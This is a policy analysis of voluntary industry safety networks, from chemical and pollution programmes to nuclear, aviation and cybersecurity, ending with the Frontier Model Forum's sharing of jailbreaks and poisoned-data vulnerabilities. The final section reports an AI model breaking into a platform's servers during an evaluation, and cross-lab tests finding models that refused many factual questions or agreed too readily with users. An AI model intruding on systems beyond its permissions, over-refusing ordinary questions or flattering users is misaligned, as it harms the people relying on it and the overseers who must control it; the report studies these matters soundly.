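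## Observational studies of voluntary industry programmes: free-riders and laggards

Industries have also set up voluntary programmes to become cleaner or safer, but nobody has randomly assigned firms to them, so researchers have compared the firms that joined with those that did not. They have done this most thoroughly for pollution, because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, since 1987. Companies estimate their own figures, so the register contains errors, but it covers both members and non-members.

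### The chemical industry's codes

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in response to this damage to the companies' shared reputation.

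Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. The codes covered pollution, accidents at plants, workers' health, transport, the safe use of products, and communication with neighbours. They specified management practices but not the results companies had to achieve. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning its production or using less paper in its offices.

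Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could revoke a company's membership, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited how far rivals could punish one another.

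Responsible Care still had much of what a demonstration network offers. The association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year where members could discuss problems, and it ran workshops on the best available methods. Leading companies could use the meetings to identify laggards, then help or embarrass them. If these activities were enough to spread better practices, members should have reduced their pollution faster than non-members.

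### Members' pollution compared with outsiders'

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the emissions they expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

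The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but Responsible Care looks much less successful when its members are compared with non-members. The table shows how much more members improved each year than non-members, so a negative figure means members improved less. For scale, the standard deviation of companies' emission scores was 0.8.

| | Companies | Plants |
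|---|---|---|
| Members compared with non-members | −0.045 (−0.072 to −0.018) | −0.021 (−0.037 to −0.005) |
| Same comparison, removing lasting differences between companies or plants | −0.070 (−0.148 to 0.008) | −0.009 (−0.050 to 0.032) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors. The estimates in the bottom row depend on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The estimate for companies almost rules out a benefit from membership, but the estimates do not establish that membership slowed anyone down.

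King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore −9 points, with a confidence interval of roughly −17 to −2.

Most of these members already belonged to the association when it created Responsible Care, so they had not joined in order to become cleaner. This removes one kind of selection effect. Large companies' emissions may still have been following a different trend from small ones', and three years of earlier data are too few to tell. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, in which case they looked dirtier than they were and had fewer easy cuts left to make.

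### Correcting for who chose to join

Selection bias can make a programme look more effective than it is, but it could also have made Responsible Care look less effective, if companies joined because they found it hard to reduce pollution and wanted help.

To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect how much a particular plant pollutes. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to make some of the promised improvements anyway. Its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can use such cases to estimate the effect of membership itself.

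An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Without correcting for the kind of company that joined, it found that members' plants emitted about a fifth more toxic air pollution per employee than similar plants owned by non-members. With the correction, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5%, which was too small to distinguish from zero (the confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase). Most of the original gap therefore came from the kind of company that joined.

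The final version, published in 2013 with data on 3,278 plants, reported a worse result. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel nearly four years of the industry's average decline. The large change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, but both versions are evidence against a substantial average benefit.

The method also assumes that a company's operations in one state do not directly affect pollution at its plants in another. If Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would rise and the analysis would make Responsible Care look less effective than it was. If Dow instead taught its Louisiana staff what it had learned in New Jersey, the analysis would overstate the programme's benefit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of such problems in statistical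 tests, but these tests cannot prove that the assumption holds.

### A better result for accidents

Pollution may have been the wrong measure of what members learned. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But after adjusting for the plants' size and hazards and for the decision to join, they estimated that Responsible Care had cut members' accidents by 69%, from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants.

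This result is the best evidence for the programme, but it is fragile. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it implies that, without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as outsiders actually had. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar ones owned by outsiders, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would still be a worthwhile fall of about 30%.

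A programme might plausibly prevent accidents without reducing pollution. An accident can cost a company a great deal in liability and insurance, and managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports, and executives from leading companies pressed those from slower ones at quarterly regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment and may never pay for itself, and practices with those drawbacks were also harder to spread among firms and farms.

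### What outside certification added

The programme changed substantially after these studies. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 13% of the original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Companies that had put the codes into practice had little left to gain from them.

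In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced a new management system that independent auditors would have to certify. Certification started in 2005. All members had to complete audits of their headquarters and a sample of their plants by the end of 2007, and then renew the certificate every three years. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme.

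Two evaluations found no clear benefit from third-party certification, the obvious remedy for free-riding. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a moderate improvement.

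The disappointing result may be due to what the auditors checked. They certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI developer has a procedure for testing dangerous capabilities without finding out whether the tests are any good.

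Audits have a better record in other programmes. The council modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In a 2013 review, Vidovic and colleagues call two studies of that standard the most systematic, one by Potoski and Prakash in 2005 and one by Toffel in 2006. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. King and colleagues, however, found no correlation between certification and reductions in emissions.

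The results may differ because a plant usually seeks ISO certification when its managers want it, while the council imposed audits on every member. The favourable studies adjusted for this, but some of the effect they found may still be due to the managers' motivation. If so, audits work best for companies that already intend to improve and do less to reform free-riders.

### The dispute over 33/50

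In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The agency wrote to about 8,100 chief executives over the life of the programme, and roughly 1,300 companies joined. These companies were responsible for more than 60% of the 1988 emissions of the chemicals.

Members received publicity, certificates and a chance to share technical information. They did not have to accept a target of their own, and could drop out without penalty. The EPA reported that the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the agency measured progress from 1988, so the total included cuts that companies had made before they received a letter.

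Khanna and Damon (1999) found that the programme reduced members' emissions in its first years. Innes and Sam (2008) also found that it reduced pollution, and concluded that companies joined partly because they expected less scrutiny from regulators.

Others attributed the fall to different causes. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied companies in 19 industry groups and concluded that emissions were already falling for reasons unrelated to the programme. The law was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. When Gamper-Rabindran excluded those two in a 2006 study and corrected for companies' decision to join, she could not attribute members' reductions in several major industries to the programme.

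Free-riding could also happen inside a company. The EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants had signed up, so its other plants could share the good publicity without doing anything. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies. Emissions fell, but a plant's own commitment had no detectable effect on them.

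If a head office joined the programme and then improved all its plants, this comparison would show no advantage for the plants that had signed up, however much good the programme had done. The study is therefore better evidence that signing up individual plants made little difference than that the whole programme failed.

*Inducing pollution prevention adoption* measured the spread of practices more directly. It reports that participants were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt methods for preventing pollution, after correcting for the decision to join. So the programme may have spread practices even if its effect on total emissions is in doubt. Some hospital collaboratives similarly changed procedures without a detectable fall in deaths.

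### Who joins, and when

King and Lenox found that Responsible Care attracted companies whose plants were dirtier than others of the same size and type. It also attracted large, well-known companies and chemical specialists, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. The 33/50 programme may also have attracted some of the heaviest polluters.

A company with a bad record might join to learn, or for the legal protection that membership can offer. King and Lenox could not tell which motive was more common, but they found no sign of a surge of heavy polluters joining Responsible Care after 1990, or of cleaner companies leaving to protect their reputations.

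When a company joins a programme may still indicate why it joined. Under the Climate Challenge programme of the 1990s, American electric utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho argued in 2010 that utilities that joined at the start were more likely to take real action, while late joiners were more likely to take part in name only. Early joiners may have been under more pressure to act anyway, so this does not show that joining early reduced their emissions. Welch and colleagues had earlier judged the programme as a whole ineffective.

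Companies that joined Responsible Care between 1991 and 1996 resembled the existing members, and their performance showed little sign of changing after they joined. A growing list of members is therefore weak evidence that a practice is spreading. If ten AI developers sign a commitment and five more sign a year later, evaluators would need to check what the five are doing differently since signing.

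### Whether laggards catch up

Dirty plants generally improved faster than clean ones in the following year, whether or not they were members. Part of this may be regression to the mean, but King and Lenox add that poor performers may have more cheap improvements left to make and face more pressure to make them.

The evidence that membership itself helped laggards is mixed. In the early version of their pollution study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the programme's effect was more favourable at dirtier plants, perhaps because those plants faced more pressure or had more to learn. But the estimated effect was a statistically significant reduction in pollution in only 77 of the yearly records for members' plants, and a significant increase in 2,459. Nash and Howard's interview study of 16 plants found that Responsible Care most influenced companies that already had an environmental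 programme, and that information flowed more easily among these companies. A laggard may need to hire competent staff before it can learn from its peers.

*Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) offers a different explanation for why only some members of 33/50 improved. Joining earns a company goodwill and less attention from regulators, which reduces the consequences of polluting. It also leads the public to check whether the company keeps its promise, and heavy polluters face the harshest scrutiny. Small polluters can therefore ease their efforts after joining, while heavy polluters have to cut their pollution.

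Their data partly fit this account. Among companies' plants that joined in the first year, those above a certain level of emissions polluted 55% less than they would have outside the programme, while those below it polluted 113% more. The increase did not appear when the analysis also included plants that joined later, so the evidence for free-riding is weaker than the evidence that heavy polluters reduced their emissions.

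Even if both figures are right, the programme would probably have reduced pollution overall. A plant expected to emit 10 tonnes that emitted 21 adds 11 tonnes, while one expected to emit 1,000 that emitted 450 saves 550. Free-riders matter less when the harm depends on total emissions. For AI risks where a single careless developer could cause a disaster, good work by the largest members would not make up for that developer's carelessness.

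Heavy polluters are not necessarily laggards, since a large, well-run plant can emit more than a small, careless one. In AI, the most famous companies will probably face the most public scrutiny, whether or not their safety practices are the worst.

### What happens to outsiders

Surprisingly, companies outside Responsible Care began to improve faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped outsiders more than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' attention to companies that had not joined. Members also had to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary, so some knowledge could have spread that way.

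Regulators may have added to the pressure on non-participants. Zhang and Khanna cite evidence that the EPA inspected participants in its voluntary programme less and turned its attention to non-participants. Comparing the two groups would then make the programme look bad, even if total pollution fell because inspectors had more time for companies that needed closer oversight.

*Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects* (Zhou, Bi and Segerson, 2020) accounts for knowledge spreading from members to non-members. According to Zhang and Khanna, this produced a larger estimate of the 33/50 programme's effect than earlier studies had found. Such spread is the most serious objection to the pessimistic studies.

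Learning by outsiders can explain why members did no better than non-members, but not why members' own rate of improvement hardly changed when Responsible Care began.

### Goals, checks and pressure from outside

Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary programmes, published between 1999 and 2007, and found disappointing results. Darnall told EPOnline (*Study*, 2008) that some members took the credit without pursuing the goals, and that the goals were often weak. Companies outside a programme sometimes set themselves harder goals. Making goals specific and demanding is an easy improvement, though the 33/50 programme shows that a national target does not oblige any particular company to do its share.

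King later argued that effective programmes have impartial checks, a forum for revising their rules, and a credible threat from campaigners or the government. He and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's inspection programme, which was backed by a regulator. These comparisons are suggestive, but the industries differ in many other ways. The introduction of certification in Responsible Care comes closest to testing one of these features separately, and it had no clear effect on its own.

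The threat of regulation can also attract free-riders. If joining brings fewer inspections, as it apparently did in 33/50, a company may gain most by joining and then doing little. To encourage an AI safety network, a government would do better to reward developers for practices that an inspector has seen working than for membership.

Outsiders could detect free-riding in these programmes because the law required every plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. Even with those data, researchers disagreed for two decades about whether 33/50 had worked. A regulator could start a similar record for AI by requiring all developers to report the same few facts, such as which tests they ran before each release, how long the tests took, and what they changed as a result.

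## Case histories from nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity

Supporters of self-regulation for AI often cite nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity, where companies already share information about dangers. The American nuclear industry also sends inspectors into its members' plants. This goes much further than Responsible Care, whose members assessed their own progress.

### Nuclear power

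In March 1979, equipment faults and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident also hurt other companies. Wallace (2011) recalls in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that the industry cancelled 100 new plants and went 32 years without a new licence. Utility executives took less than six months to form INPO.

The law gave nuclear utilities another reason to watch one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a limit. If 100 reactors shared a $1 billion shortfall, their owners would owe $10 million per reactor, however carefully they had behaved. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, describes the plants as insurers of each other. The Nuclear Energy Institute (1999) quotes an industry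 leader named Lee, who said utilities were "held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us".

INPO trains staff, analyses accidents and near misses, and helps struggling plants, but its inspections set it apart. Roughly every two years, a team spends about two weeks at each plant. Many of its members are experienced operators on loan from other utilities, so they know where to look for problems. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

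INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, where a bad score is embarrassing. A bad score can also raise the plant's insurance premium. Devanney adds that an owner outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so owners have little real choice about joining.

This resembles the coaching that worked best in NIATx 200, because visitors see how the organisation runs from the inside and come back to check. Utilities could allow these visits partly because most had a local monopoly in 1979 and were not competing for the same customers.

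#### The regulator behind INPO

INPO has no legal authority over its members, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has that authority and can close a plant. GAO found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC had occasionally decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

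The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC worked together. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the plant hadn't improved enough. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives left soon afterwards. Peer pressure probably helped remove them, but only after the regulator had made the problem public and very expensive.

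*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the best-known study of INPO, gives more credit to peers. It describes a transformation in the safety, operation and management of American plants after Three Mile Island, and presents it as a surprising success for self-regulation. As a case history of a single industry, the book can explain how pressure reached a badly run plant, but it offers no comparison with a similar industry that lacked an INPO.

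INPO keeps its reports confidential, which probably encourages staff to speak frankly but prevents outsiders from judging whether plants fix the problems inspectors find. The campaign group Public Citizen once obtained 56 INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that the group concluded the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas the group examined. An NRC spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, that INPO looks at more than public safety and so naturally produces a longer list. The newspaper could not confirm that the leaked reports were authentic.

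#### What the plants' performance shows

Supporters often point to the capacity factor, the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it could generate if it always ran at full power. The Electricity Forum's *25 years after Three Mile Island, concerns linger* cites industry figures that put it at 58% in 1980 and 92% in 2002, which means the same capacity produced almost 60% more electricity. Well-run plants break down less, so the rise is indirect evidence of safer operation. But a Greenpeace campaigner quoted in the same article thought owners were running old plants "to the verge of breakdown".

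A higher capacity factor also earns a plant's owner money. INPO's experience is therefore better evidence about safety practices that pay for themselves than about those that mainly protect other people.

Several other things changed after 1979. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises new regulations and tougher enforcement. Later, some utilities sold their reactors to companies that ran many reactors and earned more when they kept them running. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), even an INPO executive gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams and names INPO as one of several bodies that helped. INPO covers the whole American industry, so researchers can't separate these causes by comparing members with non-members.

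The safety record also cannot show whether INPO made nuclear plants safer. In 2009 testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, the industry noted that radiation from American commercial plants had injured no member of the public in over 50 years, but INPO did not exist for roughly the first 20 of those years.

Wallace counts 400 reactor-years of operation without a major accident before Three Mile Island. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 without another like it. This record suggests that plants became safer, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the risk had never changed and exactly one such accident was going to happen in those 4,400 reactor-years, it would still have fallen in the first 400 about 9% of the time. The record also doesn't show what caused any improvement.

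### Aviation

Airlines compete much harder than utilities did in 1979, but they still share a lot of safety information. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brings together airlines, pilots' unions, aircraft and engine makers, and the government. It began in 1997 with the goal of cutting the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% within ten years.

At first CAST looked for hazards mainly in past accidents. It now also uses data pooled from many airlines, including flight recordings and voluntary reports from staff. The names of airlines and crews are removed before analysts study the data.

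Pooling warnings can help reveal hazards that airlines share. In a hypothetical case, twenty airlines fly to the same airport, and each gets three warnings a year that one of its planes is too close to a hill. Each airline might dismiss its three warnings as chance, but an analyst who sees all 60 would suspect that the approach route is badly designed.

CAST's experts then compare possible remedies, such as a new route, better training or a cockpit alarm. They estimate how much each would reduce the risk and whether airlines could realistically carry it out. Once the members agree on a remedy, they adopt it voluntarily, and CAST tracks how many have done so and whether the hazard is shrinking. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* lists 127 of these measures.

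CAST's monitoring is more thorough than that of most of the hospital collaboratives, which often stopped measuring when the programme ended. It also tracks adoption separately from results, so if every airline changes its training and the warnings continue, CAST can see that the remedy has failed.

#### The 83% reduction

Supporters most often repeat the claim that the fatality risk on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. SKYbrary attributes the fall to CAST's measures. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines and belongs to CAST, credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities" in *Out Front on Airline Safety*.

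The difference could be large. If new aircraft and regulations alone would have cut the risk from 100 to 50, CAST would account for only the further fall to 17, which is 33 of the 83 points. Nobody knows the real split, and there may not be a clear one. The FAA also required airlines to install one of CAST's remedies, an improved alarm that warns pilots of high ground. CAST may have helped the industry accept the rule, but the rule bound airlines that would never have volunteered.

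Foreign airlines would make a poor comparison group. They buy the same aircraft from Boeing and Airbus, and many have copied American safety measures.

CAST's next goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. Fatal crashes had become so rare that a single one could decide whether CAST met that goal. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators found that records already showed thousands of times when planes and helicopters had come too close to each other there, but collecting this data had not ensured that anyone acted on it.

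### Cybersecurity

Attackers often use the same tools against many targets, so one victim's warning can protect others. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service shows that companies may hold back such warnings, even though they should be among the easiest safety knowledge to share.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the service, which started in 2016 under a law Congress passed in 2015. The service shares "indicators", technical clues to an attack such as a malicious web address or the sender of a fraudulent email. Participants who sign an agreement and connect their systems to a government server can send and receive indicators automatically, free of charge.

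The DHS Office of Inspector General has reviewed the service repeatedly. The figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
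| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of indicators recovered, but mostly because of one cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. The number had collapsed earlier mainly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped taking part.

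The totals are also uncertain. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that CISA could not validate its count for 2019 and 2020.

#### Why so few contributed

Most participants received indicators but didn't share any. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), 2 of the 188 participants shared indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018. This is free-riding on the scale one would expect from the economic models, though lack of skill also played a part. Some participants had incompatible software, and some asked for training in how to send information back.

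The information they received was often of little use. Of the 17 participants the inspector general consulted for that review, 11 said the indicators came with too little context to act on. A security team cannot tell from a web address alone who is using it, how dangerous it is or whether the attack is over. Because few participants contributed, the information remained poor, which gave others less reason to join or stay.

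Bad management made this worse. CISA had no dedicated staff for the service in 2017 and 2018, and by 2018 its manager was spending only a fifth of her time on it. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that CISA stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation, and that at least one major organisation had to find out about the service by itself. A better-run service might have done well under the same law.

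The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) says some companies feared that cooperating with law enforcement would bring trouble with regulators, or that sharing information would expose them to competition lawsuits. Others were tired of receiving so many threat indicators.

The participant count somewhat understates the service's reach, because companies can also get its indicators through commercial products and industry groups. For the latest review, the inspector general asked 135 participants about the service. Ten private participants said they found it useful, but those that replied were probably the most satisfied.

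#### The 2015 law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including under competition law, for sharing threat information with the government or one another, and exempts that information from public disclosure rules (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026).

Congress let the cyber information-sharing law lapse on 30 September 2025 and restored it six weeks later. It has since renewed the law for short periods, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups have asked for ten more years. The House of Representatives included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck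 in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will not support a long renewal without new limits on government pressure over online speech.

It is unclear how much the protection matters. Participation in the government's service fell from 304 to 88 while the law was fully in force, so legal protection was not enough to keep companies involved. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the law's long-term authority ended. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Existing members already have trust and routines, so a new network of AI developers might need the protection more.

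Daniel also wants Congress to update the law for AI, for example by covering distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

In 2022 Congress supplemented voluntary participation with a separate law that requires certain organisations to report cyberattacks and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service notes that the voluntary law can help to prevent attacks, while the compulsory one provides a record of those that have already happened.

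### What the cases have in common

The table compares the conditions in which each network worked.

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Aviation (CAST) | Automated Indicator Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry among members | Low at first, because most utilities had local monopolies | High over fares and routes, low over safety | High among security companies, which sell threat information |
| Visibility of failures | High to inspectors, and a major accident is public | High, because nobody can hide a crash | Low, because victims may conceal an attack or not notice it |
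| Common liability for one member's accident | Yes, by law | None, though a crash can frighten passengers away from other airlines | None |
| Inspection | By peers and the regulator | By the regulator | None |
| Penalties | Embarrassment, higher premiums and possible closure | From the regulator, which can ground an airline | None for failing to contribute |

The two networks with good reputations both had a strong regulator and failures that were hard to hide. Shared liability seems helpful but not essential, since airlines cooperate without it. Rivals can also cooperate, provided they do not compete on what they share. Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their competitors, but a security company that shares information may be giving away its product.

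These are guesses from three cases that differ in almost every feature compared. Automated Indicator Sharing had no inspections or penalties, and its manager was part-time. Either could explain its poor results. None of the cases has a control group. The detailed figures on indicator sharing cover participants and messages, but nobody has measured how many attacks the service prevented.

People who have tried to copy INPO have usually wanted to keep the regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said it would add to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

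Frontier developers are in a harder position than the nuclear utilities were, because they compete directly and outsiders may never hear about a failed test or a theft of weights. A disaster at one company would hurt the others' reputations, but ordinary liability law would not make them pay for any of the damage. Any new body for AI, including the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would need a source of leverage. A government could provide some by requiring developers to insure one another against the worst accidents, which would give each a financial reason to inspect the others.

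The choice of cases also makes networks look more effective than they are. Someone looking for a model to copy starts with industries that have become much safer. Suppose that 40 industries had networks with no effect, and that new technology made ten of those industries safer. Someone who studied only those ten would see that each had a network and could wrongly credit the networks for the improvement.

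Automated Indicator Sharing is well documented because the 2015 law required inspectors general to report on information sharing every two years, whether or not it was going well. A private network that slowly lost its members would probably have left no such record.

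## What AI developers exchange, and what secrecy and competition law hold back

AI developers have their own private network, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Those six were still its members in August 2026, when Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* noted that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all the smaller developers remained outside. The Forum publishes some of its recommendations but keeps exchanges between members confidential, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the Forum's own account of how well those exchanges work.

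### The Forum's agreement

The founders wanted the Forum to create trusted ways of sharing safety information, but members did not sign an agreement to do so until March 2025, 20 months after the launch. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year deciding what the agreement would cover and how to protect the companies legally. During that time, the Forum also tried a simpler approach, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and when OpenAI published reports on threats.

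The agreement covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a company's models. It also covers "capabilities of concern", including a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or to act autonomously.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including designing tests and improving defences against known attacks. This gives a company some assurance that a rival will not use its warning to improve a product. But the rule is hard to enforce, because an engineer who has learned how a rival's model works will still know it when working on other projects.

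### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which might come from a legitimate scientist or an attacker. In May it added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

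The Forum gave no figures to support this. Its update does not report how many items each company sent, which protocols the others adopted or whether their models became safer. All six members might contribute regularly, or one might supply nearly everything, as happened in the US government's cybersecurity service. Of the items on the list, the safety protocols come closest to a demonstrated practice, but nobody outside the Forum can tell whether any member has adopted another's.

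The Forum could publish better evidence without helping attackers. Suppose one member circulates 100 jailbreaks, and another tries them all on its own model before fixing anything. If 40 work and the second company already knew about 25 of them, it has learned of 15 new weaknesses. It could try those 15 again a month later and count how many still work. Combined totals for all members would separate the weaknesses they learned about through the network from those they already knew about, while revealing little about any one member.

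The February update also announced a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May the Forum was still working on this expansion. The pilot would give the first real evidence of whether the network can reach companies that have not chosen to join, though these companies would still have to agree to take part.

### Sharing information and reporting incidents

The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, and participants both give and receive information. A company reports an incident after something has gone wrong, usually because a law requires it to notify a government body.

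An OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. A regulator would use an incident report to learn what happened and how serious it was. Anthropic and Google would need enough technical detail, through information sharing, to check whether their own models could do the same. Without that detail, other developers could go on making the same mistake even if the regulator received an excellent report.

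The Forum argues that near misses usually belong in voluntary channels because they are too minor for a formal report. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, but the Forum represents companies that would have to obey any reporting law and would benefit from a narrow one. It recommends that those companies help define a reportable incident. If regulators hear only about serious harm and near misses stay among six companies, outsiders will learn about many dangers late.

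### Rivals test each other's models

The clearest demonstration between rivals took place in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of the models' safeguards so the tests could run properly, and published the results that August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They also refused many factual questions, which avoided mistakes but made them less useful. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and judged o3 at least as well behaved as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests. Most models from both companies sometimes agreed too readily with the user.

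A test like this can spread safety practices if a company adopts its rival's test as well as fixing the faults it finds, because a good test can help improve every later model, not just the one being fixed. It is unclear whether either company made such a change because of the exercise. Both were releasing new models every few months, so an improvement in the next model would not show that the rival's findings had caused it.

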